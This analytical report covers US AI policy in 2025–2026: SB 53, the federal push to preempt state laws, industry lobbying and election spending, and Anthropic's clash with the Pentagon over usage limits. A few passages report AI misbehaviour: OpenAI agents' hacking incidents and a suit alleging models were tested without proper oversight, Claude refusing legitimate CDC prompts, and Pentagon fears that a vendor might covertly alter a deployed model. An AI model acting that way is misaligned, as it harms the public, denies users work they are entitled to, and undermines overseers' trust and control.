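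SB 53 also places no new duties on a start-up that only adapts someone else's large model. Under the law, a company is a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computing power itself. Most AI start-ups instead build products on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

SB 53 affects only those start-ups that raise enough money to train a frontier model before they have much to sell. Amodei's defence slightly oversimplified their position, since they still have to publish basic facts, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. These duties might take up some of a few employees' time, a small expense next to $140 million of computing.

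The drafting history also counts against Sacks's claim that Anthropic was trying to keep small competitors out, because Anthropic supported an exemption for them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue threshold to an earlier draft to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. Amodei told KQED that the company did not want to "even just be accused of stifling competition", but it was accused of this about five weeks later.

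SB 53 could still help Anthropic compete with its large rivals by making them pay for safety work that it already does. This advantage would not come at the expense of start-ups, and the public might also benefit if the work prevents accidents.

Sacks was also wrong to blame the states' activity mainly on Anthropic. Colorado passed its law in 2024, and most of the hundreds of state laws deal with deepfakes, hiring software and other things that have little to do with the company. His argument about fixed costs applies much better to laws like Colorado's, which covered many ordinary businesses that used AI to make decisions. A national rule for those businesses would not have required repealing SB 53.

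### Trump's December order

Republican leaders tried again that November. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing AI laws. Trump wanted Congress to put a single federal standard into the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out.

On 11 December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. He gave three objections to state AI laws: they created fifty different regimes that were especially hard on start-ups, some forced ideological bias into models, and some regulated business beyond the state's borders. The only law he named was Colorado's, which he said might force models to produce false results.

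A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. The Constitution puts federal law above state law, but federal law here means statutes, treaties, and agency rules authorized by Congress. Trump therefore needed other ways to pressure the states, and he chose four, according to the text published by the White House.

**Lawsuits.** The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. Trump suggested arguing that the laws interfered with interstate commerce or conflicted with existing federal rules. Both arguments are hard to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected an interstate commerce challenge to a California pork law, even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. And if few federal rules deal with AI, there is little for state AI laws to conflict with.

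The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of their remaining federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed. Other agencies were to consider giving certain grants only to states that had no such laws or promised not to enforce them. Cruz had tried to use broadband funding the same way in June, but the Senate rejected it. That rejection makes the plan legally awkward, because Congress sets the conditions on federal money.

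The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones, which directly threatened laws like SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when a state law requiring AI models to alter truthful answers would conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices.

Two White House advisers were to draft a bill for Congress. The bill could not override state laws on child safety, most aspects of data centres, or the states' own use of AI. These exceptions addressed some of the objections that had defeated the moratorium, but they applied only to the bill, not to the lawsuits.

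Eight days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic became the first major lab to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

### Colorado and Minnesota

The attorney general created the task force on 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline, as Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) reported. The Commerce Department was slower. S&P Global Market Intelligence expected the department's list of onerous laws by 11 March, but six weeks after that date Axios still wrote that the department "was due to" publish it. The delay mattered because the broadband penalty and the Federal Communications Commission's work both depended on the list.

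The first big case began in April 2026, when xAI sued to block Colorado's law. The Justice Department joined the suit about two weeks later, the first time the federal government had tried to overturn a state AI law. The department argued that a company could prevent unequal outcomes only by taking race, sex and religion into account, which would violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Trump had not mentioned this argument in December. Sacks wrote that states should not make models "alter truthful output to comply with DEI", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

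Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The state then repealed the law on 14 May. Companies must comply with its replacement from 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law is narrower. Companies must tell people when an automated system has helped make an important decision about them, such as whether they get a loan or a job, and people can ask for a human to review the decision.

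This is the closest the order has come to a victory. It is unclear how much credit the Justice Department deserves, because Colorado had already delayed the law after heavy criticism from business. The administration also seems to have been slow to notice the repeal. In July it was still using the repealed law as its main example in a new proposal against state laws, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

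xAI fared worse in Minnesota, which banned "nudification" technology that makes realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, arguing that the ban restricted free speech. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the Justice Department supported xAI. That was a strange choice, because the president had signed a federal law in 2025 against publishing such images without consent.

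On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the ban. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes the judge's view that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state". But AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* shows that the judge refused mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed to sue. The ruling therefore leaves largely open whether such bans violate free speech, and xAI has appealed.

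In both cases a lab sued first and the government followed. That order could suggest that xAI was setting the Justice Department's priorities in Minnesota, but this seems unlikely in Colorado, since Trump had singled out that state's law four months before xAI went to court.

### The price of a federal law

Congress returned to the subject in 2026, but on terms less generous to the industry. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill in the House. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)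 described a stricter draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September.

| Proposal | What states would lose | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Enforcement of most AI laws, for ten years | Nothing |
| House draft, June 2026 | Laws on the development of AI models, for three years | Deal with and disclose catastrophic risks, and undergo audits twice a year |
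| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | Meet a duty of care, and accept that the government could block unsafe models |

Neither draft had become law by late October 2026. Both would give the companies relief from state duties in exchange for federal ones, which is closer to what Amodei proposed in June 2025 than to what the White House wanted then. The labs that backed the moratorium may come to regret not offering a similar trade when Congress was asking for less.

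OpenAI had changed its position by then. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, it suggested building a single federal system from the approaches of states with similar laws, because that would make a national law easier to pass. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked the state for more regulation in August 2026, after its own models had been involved in hacking incidents. If Anthropic's support for Californian rules was evidence of regulatory capture, as Sacks argued, the same argument would now apply to OpenAI.

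### Who won?

The states have prevailed so far. California's SB 53 is in force, New York and Illinois also have AI laws, and no federal statute overrides any of them. According to Addicting Info, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs have also become the main enforcers, since the Justice Department does not intend to make new AI policy by prosecuting companies. In 2025 OpenAI had hoped that an agreement with a federal agency would satisfy California, but in November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over that summer's hacks. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and of obstructing his investigation.

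Anthropic got the state law it had endorsed, and the moratorium failed, but it doesn't yet have the federal standard it says it prefers. It drew some public abuse for disagreeing with Sacks. Through the end of 2025 it kept its Pentagon award and its agreement to supply civilian agencies, so a lab could oppose the White House on this subject without losing much.

The labs and the White House both wanted the moratorium, and Republicans had majorities in both chambers, but it still failed because governors, state attorneys general and a few Republican senators had their own reasons to oppose it. The defeat is evidence that neither the labs nor the White House controlled American AI policy, and it shows that the White House could not deliver everything the labs wanted. It is not evidence that the labs lacked influence over the White House, since the two hardly disagreed.

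The industry probably also found it easier to win requests that voters paid little attention to. Few voters have an opinion about nationwide water permits for data centres, and the industry did well on those in the AI Action Plan. The ten-year ban on state AI laws proposed in a budget bill was easy to explain and easy to dislike, and it gave parents, musicians and Republican governors a reason to oppose the same provision.

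## How much influence came through money and appointments?

OpenAI and Anthropic spent little on lobbying in 2025, while some of the industry's executives and investors gave far larger sums as individuals. Several officials who shaped AI policy came from venture capital. The money and appointments gave the industry good access to the president, but it is hard to find a decision that clearly depended on that access. In the November 2026 elections, the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the races where their money could have mattered.

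### Lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending each quarter. *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns against big money in politics, found that eight technology companies spent $71 million on lobbying in 2025. Anthropic was not one of the eight, so its figure in this table comes from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

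| Company | Federal lobbying in 2025 | Change on 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | Up about 8% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.62 million | Up nearly 12% |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | Down 2% |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | Nearly eight times as much |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | More than four times as much |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | Up about 70% |
| X, which merged with xAI in 2025 | $0.72 million | Unchanged |

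Meta and Google also lobby on competition law, privacy and children's online safety. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI, so their totals are a better measure of AI lobbying. Together they spent less than a quarter of what Meta did. OpenAI spent about 23 cents on lobbying for every $1,000 of revenue.

Spending on AI lobbying can only be estimated, because disclosure forms list the subjects a company lobbied on but don't divide the money among them. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts lobbyists' earnings from AI-related work at almost $130 million for 2025. That figure covers clients of every kind and probably includes the full fees of some who cared mostly about other issues.

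Minkin, in *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, counted more than $36 million in spending by eight companies in the first half of 2025, and linked it to the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. But the full-year total implies that they spent about $35 million in the second half, after the Senate had voted the moratorium down, so this looks more like steady spending than a surge for one provision.

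Nvidia's lobbying spending surged in 2025. The restriction on its H20 chip was expected to cost it $5.5 billion, over a thousand times what it spent on lobbying that year. With so much at stake, hiring lobbyists made sense even if Nvidia doubted they would change anything.

### Gifts to the president

Altman gave $1 million of his own money to Trump's inaugural fund, according to Massoglia's *Money in Politics Roundup* (2025). Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia gave $1 million each, and Microsoft gave $750,000. SOMO's *The United States* lists OpenAI rather than Altman as a donor and puts Microsoft's contribution at $1 million. Neither source lists Anthropic as a donor.

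The fund raised $245 million, so each $1 million gift was about 0.4% of the total. Most of the big technology companies gave about the same amount, so a donation is unlikely to have won any of them special treatment, though they may have felt it was risky not to give.

Other gifts were much larger. A week before the inauguration, Tools for Humanity, another company Altman co-founded, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., the main pro-Trump fundraising group. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Trump's political committee, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. That is more than eight times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in 2025.

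Massoglia writes that the industry's spending is "already paying dividends", citing the revocation of Biden's AI order and the AI Action Plan. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) also claims that early gifts to the incoming administration brought clear "returns". The revocation is a poor example of influence through money, because the Republican platform had denounced Biden's order months before Altman donated. The Action Plan came after his donation, so money could have influenced it.

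Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon also contributed to the ballroom Trump is building at the White House. Google's case is unusual because YouTube agreed to put $22 million towards the ballroom to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over his suspended account. Google may have been seeking goodwill, giving in to pressure, or both.

On 4 September 2025, Trump gave a dinner for technology executives, including Altman, Brockman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google. He went round the table asking how much they would invest in the United States. Zuckerberg said at least $600 billion by 2028, and a microphone later caught him telling Trump that he hadn't been sure which number the president wanted. Meta presumably meant to spend much of that money anyway, but the exchange suggests that the executives knew Trump valued such announcements.

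### Officials and officers

Musk is the extreme example of both money and access. He spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump, then ran the Department of Government Efficiency until the end of May 2025. But he could not stop Trump from promoting Stargate, his main competitor's project, on the second day of the term. xAI still received its Pentagon award in July, after the two men quarreled in June. These outcomes suggest that donations and a government post did not determine which companies the administration helped.

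Otherwise, the administration recruited more from the labs' investors and suppliers than from the labs. Sriram Krishnan left the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to become a White House adviser on AI, and Scott Kupor left the same firm to run the federal personnel office. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in both OpenAI and xAI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, came from Scale AI, which supplies labs with training data. These men already knew the industry's views without being lobbied, which is how the "cultural capture" described by Moss and Carpenter could come about. But a president who wanted less regulation would also have looked for people who already agreed with him.

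Some AI companies hired people with close ties to the administration, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise it part-time. They were Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, and Bob McGrew, who had led research at OpenAI. OpenAI announced its Pentagon contract three days later. The two sides must have negotiated it before the commissions, though the timing looks bad. Meta also had an officer in the unit but did not get one of the Pentagon's frontier AI awards that summer.

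### Sacks's investments

David Sacks, the White House AI czar, had the most obvious conflict of interest because he stayed at his investment firm, Craft Ventures, while he worked on AI policy. Special government employees like Sacks can keep their investments but must normally stay out of matters that could affect them, as Fortune explained when Trump chose him. The White House can waive that rule if it decides the investments are too small to influence the employee's judgement, and it gave Sacks waivers for crypto and AI.

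Sacks sold his stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But Issue One, citing filings, says he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in AI-related companies. Michigan Public (2025) quoted Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, who called his waivers "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis. In her view, they amounted to a promise not to prosecute him.

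*The New York Times* published a long investigation of David Sacks's holdings at the end of November 2025. Sacks replied that its reporters had spent months on accusations they could not support, according to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks* (2025), and his lawyers said the newspaper had ignored the ethics guidance he received. Dozens of his friends in the technology industry defended him online.

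The number of investments is a poor guide to how much Sacks stood to gain, since almost every software start-up now claims to use AI. The kind of company matters more. Sacks argued that state AI laws were crushing start-ups, and his firm owns shares in start-ups, so his policy matched his financial interest. He may well believe his argument, but the normal rule keeps officials out of such decisions so that nobody has to judge their sincerity.

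His conflict is weaker evidence that the frontier labs captured policy. He had sold his stake in xAI, he refused OpenAI a bailout, and he attacked Anthropic. If his investments did affect his decisions, smaller AI companies probably benefited most.

In September 2025, Democrats in Congress announced an inquiry into whether David Sacks had worked more than his allotted 130 days (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation*, 2025). The Daily Signal reported that he did not serve the days consecutively, so his start and end dates alone can't show whether he exceeded the limit. When he left the post in March 2026, he became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the president's council of advisers on science and technology. Trump also appointed Zuckerberg, the investor Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's Jensen Huang to the council. It can only make recommendations,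 but these members have a great deal at stake in them.

### Two camps of donors

The industry began spending on congressional elections after the moratorium failed. It spends mainly through super PACs, campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, a network of such groups, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a national rule that overrides state laws, and Fortune (2025) reported that it would follow Sacks's policy positions. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz together pledged $50 million, as did the Brockmans. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Meta separately promised tens of millions of dollars to each of two groups of its own that focus on state politics.

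In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safeguards, tighter chip export controls, and state AI laws until Congress passes stronger ones. Anthropic (2026) explained that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposed to such policies. It gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says neither gift can be used to influence any candidate's election.

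The restriction is real but has limited significance, because Public First also has super PACs, and money that Anthropic gives for public education frees more of the other donors' money for campaigns. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network. The nonprofit had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so Anthropic had supplied at most a quarter of it by then.

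Outsiders can't trace all of this money, partly because nonprofits like Public First Action do not have to name their donors. Campaign Legal Center also filed a complaint with the election regulator accusing two of Leading the Future's affiliates of hiding their spending behind shell companies (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

### The November 2026 elections

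AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). More than a quarter of it went to one Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, was running for Congress. The table combines Stan's figures with those in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

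| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary | Buckhout lost in November |
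| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future defeated Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so he did not clearly agree with the network either.

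The industry had seemed to be doing much better earlier in the year. In April, *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw 2026) found that its groups had won nearly every race they had spent money on. Such win rates can mislead, because a group can improve its record by backing candidates who are sure to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that the AI groups modelled themselves on. Its candidates won all 74 races where they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

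Party seems to have mattered more than either AI camp's advertising in the 2026 midterms, since Republicans backed by Public First lost as well as those backed by Leading the Future. Democrats won control of Congress, and Zimmermann (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*, attributes the Republican losses to the Iran war and rising costs. Voters did reject data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", but this doesn't show that voters were punishing AI money. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

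### Did money change policy?

The technology industry's spending was followed by a policy it wanted in December 2025, when Trump signed an order aimed at giving companies relief from state AI laws. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all wanted such relief. Issue One counts the order among the industry's biggest wins and says that it "imposed a moratorium on AI regulation", but that is an overstatement because the order left every state law in force.

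The same companies had lobbied just as heavily in the first half of the year, before the Senate rejected the moratorium. In October 2024 Altman had given the legal maximum of $3,300 each to Ted Cruz, who later championed the moratorium, and Marsha Blackburn, who killed it. The outcome in December differed from July's because Trump made the decision instead of the Senate. He already wanted a single national rule, while the senators had to answer to governors and parents. The money, including the Brockmans' $25 million, may have helped keep Trump interested, but nobody can know what he would have done without it.

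Anthropic's lobbying spending grew faster than any other lab's in 2025 and slightly exceeded OpenAI's, but the administration allowed chip sales to China that Anthropic opposed, and Sacks accused the company of fear-mongering. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* describes the rising spending and the conflict together. The conflict may have caused the spending, since a company in trouble with the government has more reason to hire lobbyists, so it isn't clear that the lobbying backfired. Comparing what companies spend with what they get is also a risky way to judge lobbying, because some of the biggest increases will come from companies that are losing.

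Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Export controls were among the main subjects of its lobbying. By December, Congress was close to passing the chip restrictions Anthropic wanted, though the smuggling investigations had given lawmakers a reason to act apart from any lobbying.

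## What happened when a lab refused the government's terms?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. The administration then tried to cut the company off from the federal government and from every firm that does business with the military. A federal judge in California struck down most of these measures in August, but a month later an appeals court in Washington upheld one that keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), though the company kept growing fast. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Anthropic's punishment and said it contained much the same limits Anthropic had sought.

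### Usage policies in 2025

In September 2025, the news site Semafor reported that White House officials resented Anthropic for refusing requests from contractors working with federal law-enforcement agencies. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited domestic surveillance. The officials found the wording vague and suspected that the company's politics influenced how it applied the policy. OpenAI's policy prohibited only unauthorised monitoring, which left room for lawful monitoring.

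Anthropic was more accommodating towards the armed forces. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account, and the two sides agree on most of the facts in it. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national security work, from March 2025. By January 2026, the policy for Pentagon users allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human deciding to attack.

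These prohibitions existed only as contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude, so it might never have learned of a violation. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger at the time. Its security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the company received its Pentagon award in July 2025.

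Other labs were becoming more relaxed about military work. In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. OpenAI said in June that its policies still ruled out weapons, but neither company publicly quarreled with the Pentagon over the issue.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the military's AI website. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From 4 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

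Amodei had a different reason for each prohibition. He thought the law on surveillance had fallen behind. Much information about Americans is legal to collect piece by piece, and lawmakers had not foreseen that a model could assemble it into a detailed picture of millions of people. He also warned that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to use where a mistake could kill someone. Better models could weaken that objection but would strengthen the one about surveillance.

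On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every Pentagon contract for AI services. His memorandum gave officials 180 days, until early July, to add "any lawful use" language to the contracts, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The relevant section is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

The other suppliers resisted less. Axios reported in February that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift their ordinary restrictions for the military's unclassified work, and that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work as well. Most details of these agreements are secret, so it is hard to know whether each company gave up something it cared about or had no objection.

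Meanwhile, both sides argued their positions in public, though their private emails stayed polite. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and gave *The New York Times* an interview on the subject in February. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In one email, Amodei wrote that his proposals came from knowing how the models behave and not from "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise.

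### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". His own memorandum did not require this until more than four months later. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of some or all defence work. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

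These threats were hard to reconcile, because the label is for suppliers too dangerous to use, while the act would have treated Anthropic as too important to lose. It is also unclear whether the act would have worked. The Institute for Law & AI distinguishes between making a company deliver the same model under a different contract and making it retrain the model to remove restrictions. The law may not let the government require retraining, which could amount to demanding a product the company does not make.

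Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social, his social network, and told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately. He gave agencies that depended on Claude, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out, and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help.

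A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation on X and went much further than Trump, saying that no company that did business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this covered Amazon and Google, which supply the military and provide the chips that Anthropic runs on. Such a ban could have put Anthropic out of business. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised it.

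Civilian agencies obeyed within hours or days. The General Services Administration removed Claude from USAi, its platform for comparing models. The Treasury, the State Department and the federal personnel office cut off access to Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied a pending request to use it.

The paperwork came afterwards. On 2 March Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk that Anthropic posed, and on 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

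### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced on the evening of 27 February that it would provide models for the Pentagon's classified networks. In its public account of the agreement, it listed three limits: no mass surveillance of Americans, no use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety software around them, and involve employees with security clearances.

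OpenAI had nevertheless accepted the phrase that Anthropic rejected, which let the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes. The contract tied the limits on weapons and surveillance largely to existing laws and Pentagon policies. After a few days of criticism, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted he had rushed the deal. The company then added explicit wording against intentionally using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans.

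In a memo to staff, which The Information published on 4 March, Amodei called OpenAI's "safety layer" "safety theater" and said much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon said about it was "just straight up lies". He was angry and had just lost a customer to a competitor, so his assessment was not neutral, but he was right to ask what the limits add to the law. If they only restate the law, they don't restrict surveillance that is legal but that Anthropic still thinks is wrong.

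The agreement can support either side of the dispute. The Pentagon could say that OpenAI got its limits by accepting that the law and public officials decide what is allowed. Anthropic could reply that if the Pentagon was willing to put similar limits in writing for a competitor, the limits were hardly a threat to national security. Some OpenAI employees seem to have agreed with Anthropic. They and Google employees filed a brief supporting it in a personal capacity, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

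### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that a supplier that can prohibit a lawful operation because it disapproves has taken over part of a decision that belongs to public officials. Voters elect a president, who appoints a secretary to run the military, and Congress and the courts set the legal limits, but nobody elected Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump that filed a brief for the government in Washington, argues that a vendor's power to withhold or set conditions on critical technology can endanger an operation even if the vendor intends no sabotage.

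A Pentagon spokesman denied wanting to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or use weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. But the Pentagon would not promise this in a contract. A reasonable objection to such a promise is that somebody has to interpret it. Air defences already shoot down missiles faster than a person could approve each shot, and "mass surveillance" has no settled legal meaning. An officer who is unsure whether a use is permitted might have to ask the company's lawyers.

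Michael said this had nearly happened. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He also objected that, during a military operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military was using Claude in a conversation with a software supplier. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify any attempt to stop it.

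In his March memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a battle. Anthropic answered that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that installed models do not change. The government did not contest this, but its lawyers raised a different concern, that Anthropic might secretly build its "moral and policy judgments" into a future version.

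A third technical concern, probably the strongest, is that a model trained to refuse some requests will keep refusing them whatever the contract permits. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude would not answer some of its prompts, apparently because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Such a refusal is a nuisance at a health agency but could be fatal in combat, even if nobody intended it.

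### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argues that a company may decide what it sells. It did not try to stop the Pentagon from building autonomous weapons or from buying another company's model to run them. Hegseth had said there were plenty of other vendors, so it is hard to see how Anthropic could have a veto over military operations. The Pentagon would have a stronger case if it could not replace Claude, but then banning Claude would make little sense.

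Anthropic complained that the government had gone beyond taking its business elsewhere and had punished the company for speaking publicly. It did not claim a right to the contract. The First Amendment forbids officials to retaliate against people for criticising them. The limits had been in place for two years without trouble, and the ban came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Hegseth's announcement accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", accusations that do not fit a suspicion of sabotage.

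Anthropic also objected to the procedure. The Pentagon had threatened the company with the designation but gave it no chance to answer the technical claims in Michael's memorandum, which Anthropic saw only after it sued. With notice, Anthropic could have quickly corrected the mistake about remote access.

An unusual range of people supported Anthropic in court. Former service secretaries, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, civil-liberties groups, and a group that included Dean Ball, the main drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan, all filed briefs. Four technology trade associations also filed one, including the Information Technology Industry Council, which Anthropic left that September over chip exports. Their members sell to the government and had reason to worry that it might treat them the same way.

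### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. The first, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010 and lets him exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems. The second, section 4713 of title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Companies challenge decisions under it directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, found only one publicly reported use of these powers before Anthropic's case.

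The California case went to Judge Rita Lin, who temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. On free speech, she found that Anthropic met all three requirements of the legal test: it had engaged in protected speech, the government's response was severe enough to silence an ordinary person, and the speech was a substantial reason for that response. She relied heavily on statements by Trump and Hegseth. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly, but it did not convince her.

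Lin also found that the designation violated Section 3252. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She read it as aimed at hidden attacks, not at a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. The law also required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures and tell Congress why they would not work. He told Congress that none were available, but the record contained no sign that anyone had looked for them. The regulations required a risk assessment from the Pentagon's intelligence under secretary, and the only one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

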